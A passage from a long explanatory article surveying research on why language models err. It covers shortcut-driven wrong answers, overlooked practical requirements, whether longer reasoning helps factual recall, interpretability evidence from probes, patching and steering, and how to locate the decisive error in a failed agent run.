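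The 60.7% may also be too high, because the separate questions were yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. Claude got exactly one of the two right on 667 questions. If it had guessed the other at random each time, there would be about as many lucky guesses among the questions where it got both right. At the same 40% error rate, those lucky guesses would account for about 266 of the 424 errors, leaving about 158, or 23% of the total. That estimate is pessimistic, because in 73% of the cases with one right answer, Claude had said "no" to both questions. One of the two answers is always "yes", so answering this way can never get both right. Asking each question several times in different wordings would narrow the range.

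Supplying the profiles almost eliminated the errors, so the models had little trouble comparing two people once they had the facts. Matching words may also have helped, because Gemini wrote the descriptions from those same profiles. Without the profiles, the models were bad at recalling the decisive fact while reading a description that fitted both candidates. By the definitions used here, many TrapQA errors are therefore closer to failed recall than to faulty logic, and retrieval would fix them even though the model already knows the facts.

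Detecting the errors without outside evidence is hard. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.528, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checker that compared each answer with both profiles scored 0.987, but a system that has the profiles could give them to the model instead.

### Do frequent associations override the clue?

Hu and colleagues explain the errors by what the models saw most often in pretraining. In their account, a prompt activates cues, and each cue calls up the task that usually goes with it. Let $f_s$ be how often the cue and task of the tempting shortcut occurred together in the training text, and $f_r$ the same frequency for the correct path. Let $c_s$ and $c_r$ be the probabilities that the shortcut and the correct path lead to their own answers. The theorem says that, approximately,

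$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \geq \frac{f_s \, c_s}{f_r \, c_r}.$$

If the shortcut was more frequent in training and leads to its answer at least as firmly, the model will favour the wrong answer.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that only two paths matter, that each leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and that once the prompt has named the two candidates, nothing else in it changes the paths' relative weight. In the Witten example, the third assumption means that the clue about the Nobel Prize has no effect, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. An extension relaxes this assumption by letting the prompt raise or lower each path's weight by up to a factor of $B$. The shortcut is then sure to dominate only if it was more than $B^2$ times as frequent as the other path. For example, if the prompt can triple each path's weight or cut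 it to a third, the shortcut must have been more than nine times as frequent.

The experiment does not test the frequency claim directly. Hu and colleagues could not see the models' training text or internal activity, and they describe their evidence as behavioural. They did measure each scientist's fame, using the length, page views and external links of the scientist's Wikipedia page. All eight configurations chose the wrong candidate less often when that candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what one would expect from the frequency claim. Claude with low thinking, for example, chose wrongly 17.4% of the time in those cases and 34.2% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues infer that the shortcut ties a person to a particular award or institution. They may be right, but they did not count those associations.

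Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the others. All eight configurations missed the same ten questions. Hu and colleagues read this as a sign of shared shortcuts, but wrong answer keys could also explain it, so the keys for those ten questions most need checking.

### Walking to the car wash

The second part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions in which a tempting option ignores a practical requirement. The idea comes from a question that spread online in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash your car. Many models chose walking, although the car has to be there. In one TrapQA question, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the model has to choose between towing the trailer over and walking there without it. Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek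 36.4%.

These questions came without separate questions about the facts. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* with 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the error 54.8% of the time. The researchers kept the items that made a strong model fail, so this figure does not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

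When asked about the underlying common sense without the misleading task, models could often supply it. This is unsurprising, because the test used replies in which the model had already mentioned the problem and gone ahead anyway. The more useful finding is how often models went ahead after recognising the trap. GLM-5.1 did so in 86.2% of such cases. A consideration that appears in a model's chain of thought may not affect its answer.

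In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the cause because they varied the suspected cue, distance. They tested seven open models on trips to a car wash and a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, distance would make no difference to its answer about the car wash. Instead, each model's preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

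A model can also be right for a poor reason. If it has a habit of recommending the car, it will pass the car-wash question without considering why the car is needed. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differed by a small edit, such as moving a lamp instead of a couch, so that the requirement applied in only one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it was not. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 92% and 31%, and for human raters 96% and 10%. (The same ratings helped to select the scenarios, which flatters the humans.)

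Prompt fixes that work by themselves can fail inside longer prompts. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car-wash question in all 20 attempts. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30%. Making the model write out the situation and the task before answering raised the rate to 85%, which suggests that stating the goal mattered more than extra facts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same method on Sonnet 4.6. It worked in 100 of 100 attempts by itself, but in 0 of 20 inside one longer prompt and 6 of 20 inside another, both of the kind a company might use.

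Both studies used only a question whose right answer is "drive." When Li and colleagues scored prompts on pairs of questions, only one of 12 combinations of prompt and model improved. One prompt had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on their earlier, unpaired test, but it did not make the model better at telling when a requirement applied.

### More thinking on factual questions

TrapQA shows why people turn to longer reasoning, which cut Claude's errors from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. But it barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse.

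In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (September 2025), Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested whether test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each answer, helps with factual questions. They had 14 reasoning models answer from memory at several levels of thinking and sorted the replies into right answers, false answers and abstentions.

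Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost the same accuracy. False answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, their share rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

The main reason was a change in how often the models answered. Of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers on SimpleQA, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at the lower setting. Grok-3 mini gave fewer false answers when it thought for longer, but 93.1% of the replies that stopped being false became abstentions. Someone who tracked only false answers would have concluded that longer thinking improved Grok's knowledge and damaged gpt-oss's, when it had mostly changed how often they guessed.

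A model that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 20 right gives 20 false answers. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 70 without finding any more facts, it still gets 20 right but gives 50 false answers.

One of gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought shows how a guess can turn into a more confident claim. Asked when someone had received an honour, the model began with "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a web page that it could not see, and ended "fairly sure". Zhao and colleagues regard this as confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 17.2% of the way through the longest chains of thought, compared with 45.7% in the shortest. This is weaker support than it seems, because the longest chains were more than eight times as long. Counted in tokens, the wrong answer probably appeared later in them.

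Their mathematical argument explains why thinking cannot rescue a missing fact. Everything a model writes without outside help comes from its weights and the question. If $A$ is the right answer, $M$ the trained model and $R$ its reply to a given question, then $I(A; R) \leq I(A; M)$, where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. For an arbitrary fact with $m$ equally likely answers, the chance of failing to give the right one is at least

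$$1 - \frac{I(A; M) + \ln 2}{\ln m}.$$

Varnholt's birthday could be any of 365 dates. If training left no trace of it, the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. This is a loose lower bound, since a pure guess would fail 99.7% of the time. If the weights do contain the date, the inequality does not rule out gains from longer thinking, because the model may not have used all the information it has.

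Turning thinking on therefore has a very different effect from increasing it. With almost no reasoning, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. An average of 477 reasoning tokens raised this to 41.4% and cut false answers from 24.5% to 14.9%. On FRAMES, whose questions often combine several facts, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. But Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, stayed below 4% on SimpleQA. Its false answers fell from 77.1% to 30.0%, mainly because thinking made it decline to answer more often.

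The effect of longer reasoning can depend on whether the model has a search tool. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on questions whose answers were hard to find. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than ten percentage points.

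### Right answers that thinking overturns

Overall accuracy can hide damage to individual answers. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) compared the answers that Qwen3 models gave to TriviaQA questions with and without thinking. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model size | Wrong answers corrected (share of all questions) | Right answers overturned (share of all questions) | Share of right direct answers lost |
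|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | 21.8% |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | 10.2% |

Thinking helped models of every size, but it made the 8-billion-parameter model miss about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without thinking. On NQ-Open, another question set, that model's gains (9.4%) and losses (8.1%) nearly cancelled out. In one example, a model correctly answered without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

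Thinking may not have caused all these reversals. The models sampled their answers, so some would have changed between two runs in the same mode. Repeated runs in each mode would separate that background rate from the effect of thinking. Still, the chains of thought that ended in a reversal often contained phrases such as "But wait", which is consistent with the model being unsure of the fact and abandoning it while reasoning.

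Choosing in advance when a model should think worked poorly. With a classifier trained to make that choice, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26.6% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 27.6% when it always thought. Wang and colleagues raised the average to 29.6% with reinforcement learning that compared answers to the same question with and without thinking, and gave a chain of thought less credit when the direct answers were better. The gain is small, and they tested the method on only two small models.

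It is less clear whether training a model to reason makes it hallucinate more in general. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a full course of training reduced hallucinations and another in which reinforcement learning often increased them. It also cites evidence that when models reflect on their answers, they mostly confirm the first one they gave.

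### When the facts are in the prompt

Factual questions mix recall with reasoning. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) largely removes recall by asking models about small artificial worlds described in the prompt. A program tracks the true state of each world, so it can grade the answers automatically. Perceptual questions cover what the description shows, and causal questions cover what will happen next, such as which tiles a flood will leave passable. The table shows error rates without and with thinking.

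| World | Model | Perceptual errors | Causal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of rooms | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Grid of rooms | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% → 22.7% | 50.0% → 48.0% |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% → 10.7% | 49.0% → 44.0% |
| Chess | GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% → 7.3% | 52.0% → 13.0% |

In the grid worlds, thinking reduced the Claude models' perceptual errors but increased their causal errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting events gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate state and then reason from it. They did not test this by correcting those states and letting the model continue, so it remains a hypothesis.

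The chess results are evidence against a general rule that thinking harms prediction. With thinking, causal errors fell for all three models, and by three quarters for GPT-5.4-mini. When the models had to follow a long game without seeing the board, thinking cut Opus 4.6's errors from 29.2% to 2.1%, presumably because the model could write down the position as it went. In a third setting, based on records of software work, Sonnet 4.6 improved on every type of question as it thought for longer.

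Even within the grid worlds, "causal" questions are difficult in different ways. Neither Claude model made an error in one flooded room where o3 got 43.3% of the questions wrong. Some other levels included notices that contradicted what the model could see. An investigator should therefore test whether longer reasoning helps with the kind of prediction that failed, not with other tasks that are also called causal.

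### What extra steps can add

These results are consistent once we account for the cause of each error. Reasoning helps when its steps bring useful information into the context that would otherwise be missing. When no such information exists, the steps can only elaborate on a guess or lead the model to withhold it.

| Cause of the error | What extra steps can supply |
|---|---|
| Letters hidden in tokens | The spelling and a running count |
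| Failed recall | Related facts that help to bring out the right one, if they are true |
| Known facts not combined | The intermediate result, written where the next step can use it |
| Overlooked requirement | The goal, if the model states it and then acts on it |
| Missing fact | Nothing new, unless the model can search |

The evidence seems most contradictory on failed recall. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could recall 10% to 20% of the tested Wikipedia facts only by thinking, while Zhao and colleagues found little benefit from thinking for longer. But the first study compares thinking with no thinking, and the second mostly compares long thinking with short. A few hundred tokens may be enough to bring out a stored fact, after which the model is more likely to add doubtful details than useful ones. Gekhman and colleagues found that invented details make a wrong final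 answer more likely.

To find out which case applies, an investigator can run the failed questions several times each with no thinking, a little thinking and a lot of thinking, and count right answers, false answers and abstentions separately. If a little thinking consistently produces the right answer, the lowest setting that does so is enough. If more thinking mainly turns "I don't know" into false answers, the model probably needs a source. If it turns right answers into wrong ones, the investigator can look for the first false statement in the chain of thought. For Varnholt, that might be an invented date of death. Asking for the date in a separate conversation would show whether the model can give the correct one.

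## Evidence from inside the model

Most of the tests described so far change a prompt and count the answers. But two different causes can produce the same answers to every prompt an investigator tries. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, and change some of them while the model runs. This gives more direct evidence about causes, though people often draw broader conclusions from it than it supports.

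### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Researchers have four main methods for finding out what these components contribute.

Probes, the small classifiers that Bhatia and colleagues used on dates, test whether a layer's activations contain some piece of information. To check for the number of r's in a word, a researcher records the layer's activations on thousands of words, trains a probe to predict the count from them, and tests it on new words.

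Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe the method as three runs, though they used a faster approximation to study how small models check arithmetic. In the first run, the model reads a solution containing 5 + 8 = 16 and correctly calls it invalid, and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, the model reads the same solution with 13 in place of 16 and calls it valid. The third run repeats the second, except that the researcher replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts towards "invalid", that component carries part of the difference between the two prompts.

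Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero, to test whether the behaviour changes. Steering adds or subtracts a direction, which is a pattern of activity that accompanies a concept. Vennemeyer and colleagues used steering to separate flattery from agreement.

| Method | What a clear effect shows | What it leaves open | Why there may be no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
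| Probe | The activations contain the information. | Whether the model uses it | The classifier cannot read the form it takes. |
| Patching | The component carries part of the difference between these two prompts. | Whether it matters for other prompts | Other components carry the same information. |
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on the component. | Whether the component does this job or a more general one | Other components compensate for the loss. |
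| Steering | Activity in this direction can change the behaviour. | Whether the model normally produces the behaviour this way | The push is too weak. |

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

Some models answer 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. One explanation is that if a tokenizer splits 9.11 at the point, the model receives 11 as a separate token and may compare it with 8 as a whole number. The other explanations involve text in which 9.11 does come after 9.8. Version 9.11 of a program is later than version 9.8, 11 September is later than 8 September, and verse 11 of a Bible chapter follows verse 8.

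All of these explanations predict the same wrong answer. Most of them also predict that writing 9.80 instead of 9.8 would help, because 80 is larger than 11 as a whole number, a version or a verse. Other pairs of numbers, such as 9.8 and 9.45, are more informative. No month has 45 days, so reading the numbers as dates would not lead a model to choose 9.45, but comparing 45 and 8 as whole numbers still would.

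In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce removed neurons linked to Bible verses from a model, and its accuracy on comparisons of numbers like 9.11 rose by 21 points. This is good evidence that those neurons contributed to the errors, but weaker evidence that the model treated 9.11 as a verse. Researchers label a neuron by the text that activates it most, so a neuron linked to verses may also respond to other pairs of numbers with a mark between them.

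Sandoval (2025) reports in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* that Llama 3.1 8B made the mistake when the prompt put "Q:" before the question and "A:" before the reply, but answered correctly in a plainer format ending in "Answer:".

Sandoval first suspected that the tokens marking the format caused the error. These tokens accounted for 75.6% of the attention output in layer 10 when the model failed and 59.4% when it succeeded. But setting their share anywhere from 40% to 60% did not remove the error, so the difference seems to have been a symptom of the error.

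Copying whole layers from the working prompt into the failing one (patching) produced gibberish such as "://php". Copying only the output of layer 10's attention heads produced the right answer, but doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the opposite direction made the working prompt fail.

The evidence for this repair is weaker than it appears. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but these repeated one question at temperature zero, so they amount to little more than one trial. The paper also gives a success rate of 80% across five number pairs, but only two of the pairs produced the error, and the transplant corrected one of those two. The main text and the appendix contradict each other about which prompt format works.

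Sandoval also reports that any eight of the layer's even-numbered heads are enough for the repair and that odd-numbered heads never help. Heads in a layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so a split between even and odd heads would be strange. The result needs replication, preferably in several models.

In the failing format, the model still correctly ranked 8.7 above 8.12 and 3.4 above 3.25. It would have got both wrong if it always compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, so splitting at the point cannot fully explain this model's error. However, five pairs are too few to show what is special about 9.11.

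The explanations from Transluce and Sandoval could both be correct. The format may determine how strongly associations with verses or dates become active, and those associations may then make the model more likely to choose 9.11. Sandoval transplanted whatever differed between the formats at layer 10, without identifying what it was.

A researcher could connect the two results by measuring how active the verse neurons are in both formats and then removing them. If they were more active in the failing format, and removing them made both formats equally accurate, then the format would be causing errors by activating those neurons. If the failing format still did worse, something else about it would be at fault. Users do not have to wait for the answer, since changing the format or using a calculator is much easier than editing activations.

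### Letter counts that a probe can read

The April 2026 study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* argues that models often suppress a correct letter count. It tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 letter-counting questions, whose answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Most of the models scored little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

The researchers then trained a separate probe for each letter and layer. At the last token of a word, the probes predicted the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model then answered wrongly.

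To see what happened next, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer's activations to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. In Qwen2.5-3B, components in the last two layers together widened the wrong answer's lead over the right one by about 21 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the MLP in the last layer accounted for most of the effect, about 7.5 points.

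The main objection is that a probe can read information that the model doesn't use, or hasn't even computed. The researchers tested the probe on words it wasn't trained on, and argue that this rules out memorising. But different words share tokens, and the activations at the end of a word may only record which tokens it contains. The probe could then learn how many r's each token contributes and add them up itself, even if the model never did. Training a similar classifier on a plain list of each word's tokens would show how much of the probes' success this explains.

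The evidence for suppression has a similar weakness. The researchers applied the logit lens only to questions the model got wrong. Some layer must put the wrong answer ahead on those questions, so the results are informative only about where this happens. The wrong answer's lead also grows if a layer simply promotes "1", Qwen's usual answer, even if the right count was never ahead. A better test would ablate the late components and see whether accuracy rises.

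Another result suggests a different fault. Some of the information may never reach the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes were less accurate there than at the last token of the word.

The study is good evidence that these models retain a lot of information about letters, but much weaker evidence that they finish the count. Rabe and colleagues' small models counted better when their input included spelling, which suggests that making letters easier to use can still help.

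### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Internal evidence may also explain why a model makes up an answer instead of abstaining. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

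A known-name feature became active on names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-name feature became active on altered versions such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". When the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-name feature, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature made it invent facts about a nonexistent player.

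The unknown-name feature also reduced how strongly later heads attended to the name, including heads that normally extract facts about it. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore fail to recall facts it has learned, as well as abstain unnecessarily.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that familiar names suppress Claude 3.5 Haiku's default tendency to decline to answer. It also describes an error the model made without any tampering. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The error probably arose because the model recognised Karpathy's name but had no reliable record of his papers.

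Both studies relied on strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate features well above their normal levels, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues added a steering vector about twice as large as the activations it changed. Interventions that strong may make a model abstain through a mechanism it does not normally use. Lindsey and colleagues also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

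Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this possibility on the features that Ferrando and colleagues had published. Instead of pushing a feature far beyond its usual range, they recorded its value on a question about an unknown name and copied that value into a matching question about a known one. They measured the result as

$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{copied}} - A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{unknown}} - A_{\text{known}}},$$

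where each $A$ is a rate of abstention. Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known ones. If copying the value raises the second rate to 15%, then $\rho$ is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so the feature reproduces a tenth of the natural difference.

Copying the value of either published feature reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. The test can detect larger effects, as it did in another model for a set of 147 features that match verbs to singular or plural subjects. So although the unknown-name feature can make a model abstain, its ordinary values seem to explain little of why the model does so.

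The feature is still relevant, because refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction. That is a much broader change than copying one value at one token, so both results can be right. The model may also spread information about familiarity over several features, so a developer may not be able to fix made-up answers by adjusting this one.

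### When a model has signs that it should abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters either answer a question or abstain. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or document that lacked the necessary information. Just before each reply, the researchers calculated the margin $\Delta = z_c - z_a$, where $z_c$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and $z_a$ is the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

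The margin in favour of answering was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them. Components in earlier layers built up the preference for answering, and later components counteracted it too weakly to reverse it. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than knowledge.

That description may not fit every wrong answer. As a test of whether a question was answerable, the margin scored 0.811 on average, compared with 0.5 for chance, so the models have some relevant information overall. But on a particular question, they may have had no sign that they should abstain.

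Finding the components did not provide an obvious way to control them. Amplifying the ones that favour abstention, even a thousandfold, left false answers largely unchanged. But when a small external classifier used the activity of these components to decide whether to answer or abstain, it was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin and made 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. Internal signals can therefore help determine when to withhold an answer, even if the model uses them poorly. The classifier needs training questions already labelled as answerable or unanswerable.

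### Locating a sign error without being able to correct it

Locating a fault sometimes suggests a repair. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that small models checked sums in their middle layers, mainly by testing whether numbers in the solution matched, but computed the results in later layers. The check therefore happened before the right result was fully available. Adding activations from later layers to earlier ones made the models significantly better at detecting errors.

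*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, November 2026) shows why this cannot be taken for granted. It examines solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. Some of the problems involved determinants, which are numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers. The usual method multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid, then combines the results with alternating signs, where column $j$ has the sign $(-1)^{1+j}$. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B wrote a minus where a plus belonged and answered 323 instead of 83.

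The researchers replayed each model's own solution up to the sign and used the logit lens to find the layer where the written sign had its greatest lead. This was usually in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most. The table shows the results for determinants at the strongest setting.

| Model | Errors located in the last quarter | Wrong minus signs changed | Right minus signs changed | Right plus signs changed |
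|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |

Phi-4's errors were the most consistent in location, and it was the hardest model to steer. Its score for the sign it wrote was typically 17.8 higher than its score for the alternative, which means odds of about 50 million to one at a temperature of 1. About 15 layers also contributed to the choice. When the researchers replaced the output of the 15 most important layers with averages, the gap shrank by only 1.34.

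In the other four models, steering changed many wrong signs. A random direction of the same size changed only one of 923 wrong minus signs across both kinds of problem, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. But steering also changed correct minus signs, and on determinants it changed them more often than wrong ones. In Llama, it changed 95% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones, so applying it to every solution could easily do more harm than good. Even some of the changes counted among the errors replaced a correct sign with a wrong one.

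The same late layers write both correct and incorrect signs, and the direction represents "minus" rather than "mistake". Consistent with this, patching activations from correct solutions into wrong ones fixed almost none of them, although patching from wrong solutions into correct ones broke many of Mistral's correct answers.

The researchers found no direction that separated wrong minus signs from right ones, so a developer would need another way to tell which signs to change, such as software that calculates the determinant. That software would already give the right answer without any change to the model's activations.

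## Finding the decisive error in an agent's run

An agent may call a model dozens of times in one task as it searches, runs tools and acts on the results. If it opens the wrong record early, every later step can be sound and the final answer will still be wrong. Changing the activations behind that answer would not help much, because the model did the right thing with bad input. So an investigator first has to find the step where the run went wrong.

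*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would let the run succeed. Many later papers use this definition.

### The replay test

Suppose a user asks an agent how old Ilse Varnholt was when she died. She was born in March 1887 and died in December 1951, so the right answer is 64. The agent answers 73 because it used someone else's birth year, 1878. The number 73 first appears near the end of the log, where the agent correctly subtracts 1878 from 1951. Because the wrong answer first appears at that step, a developer might mistakenly decide that the agent cannot subtract and give it a calculator.

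A replay test can show whether a suspect step was decisive. The investigator keeps everything before that step, replaces the step and lets the agent redo the rest. Because sampling can change the outcome, the investigator runs the new version several times and compares the results with a control, which keeps the original step and reruns only what follows. The table shows what ten reruns of each version might give.

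| Step | What the agent did | Replacement | Right with the replacement | Right with the original step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for "Varnholt" and found two people | Search another catalogue that lists the same two | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 2 | Opened the record of a Varnholt born in May 1878 | Open the chemist's record | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | Found that the chemist died in December 1951 | Confirm the date in a second source | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
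| 4 | Subtracted and got 73 | Subtract again with a calculator | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | Answered 73 | Answer 64 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The decisive error is step 2. Replacing step 5 works even better, but only because the replacement contains the answer, which is why the definition specifies the earliest step. Three of the ten reruns for step 1 also succeed, because the agent has to choose between the two records again and sometimes picks the right one. Without the control, an investigator might credit the new search for those successes.

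*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this control into a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs. The diagnosing model chooses a step and proposes a new action for it. Its score is the success rate of reruns with the new action minus that of reruns with the agent's original action. For step 2 in the example, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The benchmark has 62 failed runs from the simulated back office of an online shop. When researchers replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, changing nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Anyone who counts every success after a replay as a repair would therefore include runs in which nothing was repaired.

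Canale and Soulis used five reruns of each version, which is reasonable for an average over 62 runs but a small sample for diagnosing a single run. If a replacement makes no difference and the agent succeeds 40% of the time either way, the version with the replacement will still have at least two more successes than the original about one time in six.

A repair can also work at more than one step in a run. In one example, an agent finished a 44-step compensation case by sending the customer an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five reruns, compared with one when it sent the original email. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded three times, compared with none when that step was unchanged. If that difference is real, step 34 is the better candidate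 for the decisive error because it came earlier, although rewriting the email is the more reliable repair. Another model changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent then never succeeded, compared with three successes with the original amount.

### Reading the log instead

Most automatic methods give a model the log of the failed run and ask which step caused the failure, without rerunning anything. Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark to test this, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method in 2025 named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

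*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the original methods with newer models and compared them with later methods. Its own method maps which earlier results each step used, then traces suspicious results back to their source. In one Who&When log, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings and answered five instead of six. The wrong count appeared at step 19, but the agent had already overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings at step 16, after retrieving a correct table at step 12. The method traced the error to step 16, as the annotators had.

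The table shows results for five methods, all using the model GLM-5.2. The last column comes from 300 runs in a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026).

| Method | Right agent, Who&When | Right step, Who&When | Right step, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Check one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Repeatedly halve the log | 54.9% | 31.5% | 64.3% |
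| ErrorProbe, which traces back from symptoms | 59.8% | 43.5% | 70.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 80.3% |

A newer model still found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it read the whole log at once, so changing the model did not help much without a better way to search. The best method named the wrong step in almost half of the Who&When runs.

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher, and the choice of benchmark affects scores more than the choice of method. Its makers started from successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to some step, and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, so the cause is known without relying on an annotator's opinion. But a planted error may stand out more than a natural one, and the runs average just 7.5 steps, a length at which a random guess would be right about 13% of the time.

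Many papers report only their improvement over earlier methods. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports relative gains of 36.59% and 13.51% on the two halves of Who&When. The first could be a rise from 14% to 19% or from 40% to 55%, and a developer would trust a method far more at 55% than at 19%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement of up to 8.27% in step accuracy. *AgenTracer* (2026) describes a small model, trained on replayed and deliberately broken runs, that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%.

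### Where log reading goes wrong

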